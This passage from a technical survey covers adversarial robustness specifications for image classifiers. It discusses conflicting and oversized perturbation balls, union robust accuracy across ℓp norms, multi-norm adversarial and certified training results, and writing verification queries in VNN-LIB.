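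The theorem assumes that the classes are separated everywhere, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues accept that the measured separation doesn't guarantee a perfect classifier for new images. This matters less for a finite list of specifications, because the distances between the listed images determine whether their balls overlap. But a list built from a test set requires the distances between test images, which the table doesn't include.

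To check that ordinary networks could do this in practice, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. Accuracy under attack reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Without that access, the best CIFAR-10 network in their main comparison reached 48.58%. Both CIFAR-10 networks faced the same perturbation size on the same images, so conflict between specifications cannot explain the gap. The ordinary networks had failed to generalise from the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives the same diagnosis. A 2023 survey, *It Is All About Data*, describes similar evidence that the estimated minimum risks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are lower than what the best defences achieve.

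Later work mostly agrees that the classes are separated, but its tests are less direct. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet should satisfy its separation condition, because a small perturbation rarely turns a dog into a cat. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measured the distances again and found them larger than the perturbation size, though the relevant comparison is with twice that size. *OCCAM* (2024) found that images from different classes among Tiny ImageNet's 200 are typically a non-zero distance apart, but it measured distances between features extracted by neural networks, which do not show whether balls in pixel space overlap. It also found 4 duplicates with different labels among 40,000 images. Anyone with a particular list of images can check whether the balls overlap by computing the distances directly, which requires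 no model and involves about 50 million pairs for 10,000 images.

### Balls that are too large

A list of specifications can be wrong even if its entries don't conflict. Suppose x is an image of a 3, and x′, an image within the allowed distance of x, looks like a 5 to any reader. The specification for x requires the network to classify x′ as a 3. If x′ were also listed with its correct label, R(x′) would be empty. But without that entry, the specifications look consistent, and a verifier may certify a network for misclassifying x′.

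In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such images from MNIST. Their program took a test image, searched for the closest training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image towards it within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

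| ℓ∞ radius | Success of the automatic method | Success of the hand edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Yang and colleagues' training distance of 0.737 means balls around MNIST training images don't overlap until their radius reaches about 0.37. A radius of 0.3 therefore passes the overlap test, yet people read about a quarter of the hand-edited images as a different digit. Distances between images in a dataset give only an upper limit on a sensible radius, because the dataset doesn't contain every image a person could recognise.

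One network in the study was proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test images at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its predictions matched the original label 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, the match with human labels fell to 12%. The proof was mathematically correct, but for many of these images the specification required the wrong answer.

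Both problems occur on CIFAR-10 at similar radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite defences that aim for robustness at 32/255, or about 0.125. Twice that is 0.25, which exceeds the smallest training distance of 0.212, so some of the specifications conflict. They also cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. Twice 25/255 is 0.196, so the training balls don't overlap at that radius, but the perturbations can still change what people see.

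Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet image using a change of ℓ2 size 19. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) gives a typical distance between two ImageNet images of about 130. If the two papers use the same image size and pixel scale, the change was about a seventh of that distance. Small objects are easier to replace because covering them changes few pixels. A single radius for a whole dataset may therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

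### Building a function that meets the whole list

The function at the start of this section was defined separately for each input, so its output could jump between nearby inputs. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* gives a construction that is continuous under mild conditions and that ordinary training can adjust.

The construction gives each specification i a proximity function pᵢ(x), which is 0 inside Tᵢ and rises towards 1 further away. These functions blend the region-by-region predictors described earlier: one for each combination b of specifications that apply together, and an unrestricted one for uncovered inputs. The weight of each predictor is

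w_b(x) = product of (1 − pᵢ(x)) for i in b × product of pᵢ(x) for i not in b,

and the final output F(x) is the weighted average of all the predictors' outputs, divided by the total weight.

If x lies in Tᵢ, then pᵢ(x) = 0, and every predictor that ignores specification i has weight zero. The outputs of the remaining predictors all lie in Sᵢ. Since Sᵢ is convex, their average lies in Sᵢ too. This holds for any setting of the adjustable weights, so the guarantee applies before, during and after training.

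For the two points with radius 0.1, let each pᵢ rise in a straight line from 0 at the edge of its ball to 1 at a distance of 0.1. Let the three predictors return −1 for the first ball, 1 for the second and 0 for uncovered inputs. At the input 0.1, only the first ball's predictor has any weight, so F is −1. At 0.15, all three have equal weight and F is 0. At 0.2, only the second ball's predictor has any weight, so F is 1. The slope at the midpoint is about 27, more than the minimum of 20, because F does not rise in a straight line across the gap.

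Where input sets overlap, their safe sets must have an output in common, or the predictor for that region cannot exist. With a radius of 0.2, the construction fails at exactly the inputs where R(x) is empty.

The paper's main experiment used VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb". An advisory is "unsafeable" in a state if following it could leave the aircraft with no safe advisory later. Under the specifications, an unsafeable advisory must not get the highest score. Nine specifications could produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but many never occur, and the experiment needed only 30 predictors, which shared their first four layers. The network grew from 270 to 2,880 nodes.

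| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Unsafeable advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | standard | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | safe predictor | 96.69% | 0.00% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | standard | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | safe predictor | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The guarantee barely reduced accuracy here, although the researchers first had to tighten the specifications. They required an unsafeable advisory to have the lowest score, because the set of scores in which a given advisory is not the highest is not convex. Some aircraft states have no safeable advisory, which could create a real conflict. If all nine specifications applied in such a state, no output could meet them, because some advisory must score highest.

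For separate balls around 10,000 test images, the construction would need 10,001 predictors, and the predictor for each ball could return the label of its image. The result would meet every specification but might be useless on any other image. Proving that a list of specifications is satisfiable therefore rules out conflict without showing that a useful model can satisfy it.

### Conflicting safety constraints in control theory

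Control engineers face the same problem when a machine has to obey several safety constraints at once. They often use control barrier functions. Such a function h is non-negative in the safe states. In each state, the machine's action u must satisfy a linear inequality that keeps h from dropping below zero. The state corresponds to a network's input x, and the action corresponds to its output. The set of actions that satisfy every inequality corresponds to R(x).

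Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, point out that each inequality can have a solution even when no single action satisfies them all. They also give an exact test for inequalities of the form aᵢ·u + bᵢ ≥ 0 when the action u has no size limit. A common solution exists exactly when every set of non-negative multipliers that makes the weighted sum of the aᵢ zero also makes the weighted sum of the bᵢ non-negative. For example, adding u − 1 ≥ 0 and −u − 1 ≥ 0 gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no action satisfies both. Two classes cannot each beat the other by a positive margin for the same reason, as shown earlier.

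Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, check whether constraints are compatible across a whole region of states. Their algorithm covers the region with cubes and solves an optimisation problem at the centre of each to find how much slack the best action leaves. If the slack is negative, the constraints are incompatible there. If it is positive, a bound on how fast the constraints change shows how far around the centre they remain compatible. The algorithm divides any part of the cube beyond that distance into smaller cubes and repeats the test.

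In their example, a system with two state variables has to stay between an inner and an outer ellipse. With each action component limited to between −3 and 3, the algorithm proved the constraints compatible in three rounds and 169 seconds. None of the 200 squares passed in the first round, 3,204 of 4,869 passed in the second, and all of them passed in the third. With the limit lowered to 2, the algorithm took 23 seconds to find a state, (−1.5, −1.25), in which the best action falls short by 0.36.

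At that state, the outer ellipse requires 1.75u₁ + 1.05u₂ to be at least 5.96, but the largest possible value is 5.6 when u₁ and u₂ are each limited to 2. The conflict is between the outer safety constraint and the action limit, so relaxing the inner constraint would not help. Limits that apply to every output should therefore be listed as specifications too.

The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method suits only small systems. A grid over 784 pixels is infeasible, but norm balls don't need one because the distance test can be used instead.

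*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies shields, which are programs that override a learned controller's unsafe actions. The method computes one safe controller for each possible obstacle in advance. When the robot sees which obstacles are present, the method keeps only the actions that all the relevant controllers allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, even though each controller allows some action there. The algorithm removes such states, then any action that might lead to them, and repeats until every remaining state has a safe action. In robot navigation tests, this was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at each step.

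Unlike a robot, which can steer away from a state in which its constraints conflict, a network has to produce an output for every input it receives. An attacker may choose an input on which the network's specifications conflict.

*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) joins several safe regions into a larger one. An earlier method required all the barrier conditions to be compatible everywhere in the combined region. *SafeSpace* requires compatibility only among the conditions whose own safe regions contain the current state. This is close to moving from the merged safe set to R(x). In a simulation, a satellite could follow a path around the border of its permitted orientations with five such regions, but not with only one.

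### Diagnosing a zero

When the measured robustness under a merged specification is zero, the following checks distinguish the possible causes. The first two need only the specifications, so it makes sense to do them before examining the model.

1. **Find safe sets that have no output in common.** For classifiers that must win by a positive margin, these are all the pairs with different classes. Other safe sets may require larger groups. Three specifications that each demand a confidence of at least 0.4 for a different class are compatible in pairs, but together they need a total confidence of 1.2. For convex safe sets in m dimensions, groups of up to m + 1 are enough, by a result known as Helly's theorem. Include any limits that apply to all outputs.

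2. **Check whether their input sets share a point.** For two balls in the same norm, compare the distance between the centres with the sum of the radii. For polytopes, solve a linear program. Use the original input sets, since boxes drawn around them may overlap when the sets do not. At a shared point R(x) is empty, and the conflict is real. The remedy is to correct a label, reduce a radius or accept more outputs for an ambiguous input.

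3. **Look for cross-requirements.** If R(x) is never empty, take an input x at which the model fails the merged specification. As before, the failure at x comes from merging if f(x) lies in R(x). One such input doesn't clear the model, so verify each specification on its own input set as well. If they all hold, merging accounts for the entire zero.

4. **If f(x) lies outside R(x), examine the model.** More training may help, unless the slope needed between nearby balls exceeds what the network allows.

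None of these checks detects a ball that is too large for its label. To detect that, someone has to look at altered images near the edge of the ball.

A measured robustness of zero may have more than one cause. Removing the SVHN image with two labels would resolve a real conflict, but robustness under the merged specification would still be zero because the remaining images show different digits.

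## Several kinds of perturbation around one input

Merging specifications loses nothing when they all concern the same image and accept the same outputs. This is the most common case in practice. An engineer has one labelled image and wants the network to keep the label under small ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, small rotations, and patches, which are arbitrary changes to one small region. Each perturbation type has its own input set, but they all share one safe set, the outputs in which the true class scores highest.

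The safe sets stay identical only if every allowed change preserves the label. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so unlimited rotations would need a different safe set. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) limits rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to three pixels.

Merging specifications across a whole test set would again require the network to classify every altered 3 as a 7. Researchers therefore merge the perturbation types separately for each image, test the network on each merged specification, and count the images for which it meets the specification.

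### Union robust accuracy

That count gives union robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation of every type. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure, because the unaltered image belongs to every input set.

The accuracies on the individual types do not determine the union accuracy. Suppose a network withstands ℓ∞ changes on 60 of 100 images and ℓ2 changes on 65. If the 60 are all among the 65, the union accuracy is 60%. But the 40 images that fail under ℓ∞ and the 35 that fail under ℓ2 could all be different, in which case 75 images fail and the union accuracy is 25%. In general, for accuracies a₁, …, aₖ written as fractions,

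max(0, a₁ + … + aₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ union accuracy ≤ min(a₁, …, aₖ).

The lower limit on union accuracy falls quickly as perturbation types are added. With three types, a network could score 66% on each and still have a union accuracy of zero.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) splits the union error into the error on the perturbation type with the most failures and an "alignment error", the share of images that withstand that type but fail on the other. In the example, the first part is 40% and the alignment error can be anything from 0 to 35%. A network with no alignment error has the highest union accuracy that its individual accuracies allow.

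The union accuracy of measured networks is often close to that upper limit. One of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks withstood ℓ∞ attacks on 65.7% of images and ℓ1 attacks on 62.5%, so its union accuracy could have been as low as 28.2%, but it was 61.1%. Tramèr and Boneh infer that most images are either robust to both types of attack or to neither, perhaps because some images are easier to classify. However, a network described below falls almost 9 points short of its upper limit, so the only way to know a network's union accuracy is to record the results image by image.

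Averaging accuracy over perturbation types hides failures that testing on their union reveals. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower.

Union accuracy can be estimated using attacks or proofs. An attack-based evaluation counts an image as robust if no attack succeeds, so it gives an upper bound on the true union accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it counts an image only if a sound verifier has proved it robust to every perturbation type.

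### Covering the union with one ball

Many verifiers accept a box or a single norm ball, and the union of an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball is neither. An engineer might replace the union with one ball that contains it. A proof for the larger ball would be sound, but the test would again be conservative.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, about 0.031. A corner of that ball changes every number by 0.031, which is an ℓ2 distance of

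√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

An ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball therefore needs a radius of 1.74, while the usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, the larger ball has more than 10^1,600 times the volume of the smaller one. Much of the extra volume contains changes that the network was never required to withstand. For instance, raising 100 of the numbers by 0.17 is an ℓ2 change of 1.7, which lies inside the larger ball but outside both original balls and the usual ℓ1 ball of radius 12.

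A covering box is worse. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains images in which one value changes by 0.5, so a box around it must allow every value to change by 0.5 at once. That box contains the plain grey image with all values at 0.5, whichever image is at the centre. The input sets of any two images with different labels therefore overlap, and a list of specifications that may have been satisfiable no longer is.

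Running the verifier once for each type, on that type's own input set, avoids all this.

### What ℓ1 and ℓ∞ proofs imply for the norms between them

Proving robustness for two norms can sometimes make a proof for a third unnecessary. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) derived the guarantees that proofs for an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ together imply for every ℓp norm in between.

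For ℓ2, the answer depends on the closest input that lies outside both balls. If an image has d numbers and neither ball contains the other, the ℓ2 distance to that input is

√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) ).

With ε₁ = 12, ε∞ = 8/255 and d = 3,072, this is about 0.22. The closest uncovered input differs from the original by 8/255 in one number and by about 1/255 in each of the others, so that the changes add up to 12. The usual ℓ2 specification has radius 0.5, which is larger than 0.22, so it still needs its own proof.

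The guarantee is much stronger for an affine classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants. The inputs on which the true class beats a given rival then form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space that contains both balls also contains their convex hull, the smallest convex set around them. Croce and Hein give the ℓ2 distance to the closest input outside the hull as

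ε₁ / √( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α² ),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. This is close to √(ε₁ε∞) and does not depend on the number of dimensions. For the same radii it is about 0.61, so an affine classifier with both proofs meets the ℓ2 specification at radius 0.5 automatically.

A ReLU network is affine only within separate regions of the input space. Croce and Hein therefore apply the formula with smaller radii, which extend only to the edge of the region around the image or to the decision boundary, whichever is closer. They also add a term to the training loss that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training images in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the results for all three norms together after this training, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset.

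| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius | Union accuracy under attack | Certified union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 56.5% | 47.1% |
| German traffic signs | 4/255 | 0.2 | 3 | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 2 | 36.2% | 35.4% |

The radii are small, and accuracy on unaltered images falls sharply, to only 53% on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies are still far above those of the alternatives. An MNIST network trained against attacks in all three norms reached 95.1% under attack, but the verifiers could not certify it on any image, so its true union accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 95.1%.

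A network that is not affine can be correct at every point in both balls and still be wrong elsewhere in their convex hull. Tramèr and Boneh looked for such failures with attacks that mix two types of perturbation, for example an ℓ∞ change at 30% of its full size and an ℓ1 change at 70%. For two norm balls, these mixtures fill exactly the convex hull.

| Dataset | Types | Union accuracy under attack | Accuracy against mixtures |
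|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |

The small drop for the two norms suggests that the network is nearly affine close to the images. Mixing noise with rotation reduces robustness much more, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that under certain conditions, even for a linear classifier, a mixture is a stronger attack than choosing either perturbation alone. None of these failures violates the original specifications, because a mixture may lie outside all of their input sets. An engineer who expects combined changes can add the mixtures as another input set with the same safe set.

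### Training objectives

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a network robust. For each training image, an attack searches the input set for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. With several perturbation types, the algorithm can combine the losses in several ways.

Let Lₚ be the highest loss that the attack of type p finds for an image. The "max" objective trains on the largest Lₚ, and the "avg" objective trains on the mean over all types. Suppose one network has losses of 1 and 9 on two types, and another has 6 and 6. The first network has the lower average (5 against 6), but the second has the lower maximum (6 against 9). Only the max objective corresponds to the union, because an image fails if any one type of attack succeeds.

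Both objectives require running every attack on every image, so the computation grows with the number of types. A faster method picks one type at random each time. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm for each small batch of images. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a refinement that picks a type more often when the network is weak against it. Jiang and Singh (2024) conclude in *RAMP* that random choice gives slightly better union accuracy than averaging, but does not match worst-case training because the network is not always trained on the strongest attack.

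Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, pointed out a weakness in the max objective. It runs each attack separately and compares them only at the end, so no attack makes use of the whole union. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation.
2. From the current perturbation, take one step for each norm in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm. For ℓ∞ this shifts every number by the same amount, for ℓ2 it follows the gradient, and for ℓ1 it changes only the few numbers that matter most.
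3. Move each result back into its own ball if it has left it.
4. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and repeat from step 2.

The perturbation can switch between norms from step to step, but it always lies in at least one of the balls. Maini and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Every column except the first shows accuracy under attack.

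| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained on ℓ∞ alone has the best ℓ∞ accuracy and the worst union accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) lists this sharp drop in robustness under norms not used in training as a persistent problem.

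Avg beats max here, which is odd because max is the objective that matches the union. On MNIST the order was reversed, with max at 42.1% and avg at 34.9%, while MSD reached 58.4%. That max network is the one that fell almost 9 points short of its upper limit, with individual accuracies of 51.0%, 61.9% and 52.6%. Maini and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to training that settles on poor solutions. An objective that matches the union helps only if the attacks used during training find the worst perturbations.

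Tramèr and Boneh found why those attacks can fail on MNIST. Their networks learned a first layer that ignores pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ change of at most 0.3 has little effect on the layer's output. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack may push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient-based attack cannot use the gradient to choose which pixels to change. The networks therefore seemed robust in training. When the evaluation included attacks that do not use gradients, the best union accuracy for the three norms was 52.4%.

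### When robustness to one type excludes another

Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better against them, on average, than random guessing. They constructed a data distribution for which small ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations are mutually exclusive.

Each data point has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The feature x₀ equals y with a high probability p₀, and −y otherwise. The remaining features x₁, …, x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. Each of these features alone carries very little information about the label, but their sum predicts it well.

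For example, let p₀ be 0.95, α be 2 and d be 10,000, so that η is 0.02. The ℓ∞ attack may change every feature by 2η = 0.04, and the ℓ1 attack may make changes whose sizes add up to 2. One classifier outputs the sign of x₀, and another outputs the sign of the sum of the other features.

| Classifier | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of x₁ + … + x_d | 2.3% | 97.6% |

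The ℓ∞ attack is too small to flip x₀, but it can shift the sum of the other features by 400, from a mean of 200 to −200. The ℓ1 attack can flip x₀ but hardly affects the sum.

The proof applies to every classifier. Suppose a point has label +1 and the ℓ∞ attack lowers each of x₁, …, x_d by 2η. These features now look like those of a −1 point, while x₀ still looks like +1. Now suppose a point has label −1 and the ℓ1 attack flips x₀. Again x₀ looks like +1 and the other features look like −1. The two attacked points have the same distribution but different correct labels, so any gain in accuracy on one lowers accuracy on the other by the same amount. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add to exactly 1, and stronger attacks can only lower the sum. The union accuracy cannot exceed one half, which a classifier achieves by always answering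 +1.

The result depends on x₀ being independent of the other features given the label, and on each attack being just large enough to reverse one group of features. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.9 instead of 2, the attack could not change the sign of x₀, and the simple classifier that uses x₀ would be 95% accurate against both types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

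Some function meets every specification around a moderate number of sampled points, so the theorem does not describe a conflict like those in the previous section. Two points drawn from this distribution typically differ by about 1 in each of the 10,000 weak features, which is far more than the attacks can make up, so the input sets around the sampled points do not overlap. However, the function cannot also do well on new points. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks for several perturbation types showed a similar gap, with 100% accuracy on training images and much lower robustness on test images.

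A slightly weaker theorem covers ℓ∞ changes and rotations. In its setting, a rotation hides x₀ by moving it among the other features. If x₀ can move to 49 positions, as with shifts of up to three pixels, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against ℓ∞ changes and another can do the same against rotations, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% over the two.

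On real images the loss of accuracy was much smaller. Separate CIFAR-10 networks reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 2000/255. Without any trade-off, a single network could have had a union accuracy of 66.2%, and the best one reached 61.1%. For ℓ∞ changes and rotations on MNIST, a single network could have reached 91.4%, and the best one reached 83.8%. Real images evidently contain features that withstand both types of perturbation, though the networks did not make full use of them.

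### Recent results under attack

By 2024, the standard test on CIFAR-10 used radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Jiang and Singh noticed that a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks loses much of that robustness after one pass of further training on ℓ1 attacks. Their method, RAMP, adds a penalty that keeps predictions similar under the two attacks for images the network still classifies correctly under the original attack. It reached a union accuracy of 53.3% starting from a robust network, 44.6% training a smaller network from scratch, and 29.1% on ImageNet. Jiang and Singh concentrate on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ because the convex hull of those two balls contains most of the ℓ2 ball, which is consistent with the radius of 0.61 calculated above.

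*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's framework, and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two other sets of radii. The first set is 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of only 0.43 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, so the ℓ2 specification implies the ℓ∞ one, and the union accuracy tests only two types of perturbation, ℓ2 and ℓ1. In the second set, the radii are 8/255, 1.5 and 12, and no ball contains another.

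*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses several sets of weights, rather than one, to resist different kinds of perturbation. Zhang and Wang trained one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then found a curve of intermediate weights along which networks also perform well. They chose four networks from this curve, the best on unaltered images and the best for each of the three norms. In the layers that matter most for robustness, a router sends each input to one of four experts with weights from these networks. The other layers are shared.

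They compared the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method based on the same kind of curve, using attacks from the standard AutoAttack collection. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 8/255, 0.5 and 12. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they were 4/255, 2 and 75.

| Dataset | Method | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
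| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.7% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.7% | 17.6% | 33.2% | 24.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 19.7% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.2% | 40.5% | 50.7% | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.9% | 38.2% | 49.8% | 62.1% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.6% | 42.0% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 39.7% |

Using experts in five layers instead of three raised the union accuracy to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on ImageNet-100.

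An attacker can also exploit the router. Tramèr and Boneh warned in 2019 that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. Zhang and Wang tested this with an ℓ∞ attack that steers inputs towards the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert fail. Accuracy fell to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, below the ℓ∞ accuracies in the table. If the attack stayed within the same radius, the true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 14.6%, below ERMC's score under AutoAttack.

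Choosing more specialised experts increased the contrast. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack rose from 42.0% to 47.5%, but under the steering attack it fell from 38.2% to 15.7%. An engineer who relied on the ordinary attack would have picked the network that was weaker against the steering attack.

Progress on union accuracy has been slow. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), which studies whole ranges of perturbation sizes, describes as limited the gains from training on several attacks, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles. Most of these methods also need the full list of perturbation types before training starts. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead adapts an existing network to each attack that appears later. Adding a perturbation type cannot raise a network's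 union accuracy and may lower it, so two union accuracies are comparable only if they cover the same types and radii.

### Certified training for several norms

Training for certified accuracy replaces the attack with bounds that a verifier can compute. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks only the range of each unit over a box of inputs. It certifies the image if the lower bound on the true class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

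Certified robustness in one norm transfers poorly to another. Jiang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. A network trained for certified ℓ∞ robustness had a certified accuracy of 6.0% for ℓ2, and one trained for ℓ2 had 0% for ℓ∞.

CURE trains for both norms. A box enclosing the whole ℓ2 ball would contain the plain grey image, so CURE searches a slightly smaller ℓ2 ball for the perturbation with the highest loss, draws a small box around that perturbation, and propagates only that box. The resulting loss is not a sound bound for the whole ball, so the certificates come from a separate verification after training.

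CURE can combine the two losses by taking a weighted sum, taking the larger one, or assigning half of each batch to each norm. It can also add a penalty that reduces alignment error. For images it already certifies under one norm, the penalty pulls the score bounds under the two norms together, much as RAMP does with predictions.

The abstract gives certified union accuracies of 32.0% on MNIST, 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The introduction presents the same numbers as improvements of "up to" that much, so they may be gains over earlier training rather than final accuracies. Either way, they are not directly comparable with RAMP's 53.3% on CIFAR-10, which is an accuracy under attack and includes ℓ1.

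Jiang and colleagues also tested certified robustness to changes not used in training. For CIFAR-10 they report 6.8% for geometric changes, such as rotation and scaling, and 16.0% for patches. Again, it is unclear whether these figures are gains or final accuracies. Their measure averages over the kinds of change, so it does not give the share of images that withstand all of them.

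## Checking every specification without merging them

For a network with fixed weights, nobody has to merge specifications in order to check them together. Joint satisfaction requires that

for every i and every x ∈ Tᵢ, f(x) ∈ Sᵢ.

A verifier looks for a counterexample, so it works with the negation:

for some i, there is an x ∈ Tᵢ with f(x) ∉ Sᵢ.

Any counterexample to the list is a counterexample to at least one specification in it, so the verifier can run k independent searches, searching T₁ for an output outside S₁, T₂ for an output outside S₂, and so on. The network violates the list if any search finds a counterexample, and satisfies it if all k searches end in a proof that none exists.

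Negating the merged specification would instead give f(x) ∉ Sⱼ for some j that may differ from i, so the search would also cover the cross-requirements.

Since a single counterexample settles the joint question, it makes sense to run a quick attack on every specification before trying to prove any of them. The latest competition results, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), support this order. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that runs a standard gradient attack and then computes fast bounds, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. It produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for the winner.

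### Writing the query

Most verifiers read specifications in VNN-LIB, the standard file format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true at once. The user therefore has to negate the specification by hand so that the file describes a counterexample, and a result of "unsatisfiable" means that the specification holds.

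Take specifications A and B from the earlier example, which allow inputs within 0.1 of 1 and 2 and accept outputs within 0.3 of those values. Apart from an opening line that gives the version, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (or
  (and (>= X[0] 0.9) (<= X[0] 1.1)
       (or (< Y[0] 0.7) (> Y[0] 1.3)))
  (and (>= X[0] 1.9) (<= X[0] 2.1)
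       (or (< Y[0] 1.7) (> Y[0] 2.3)))))
```

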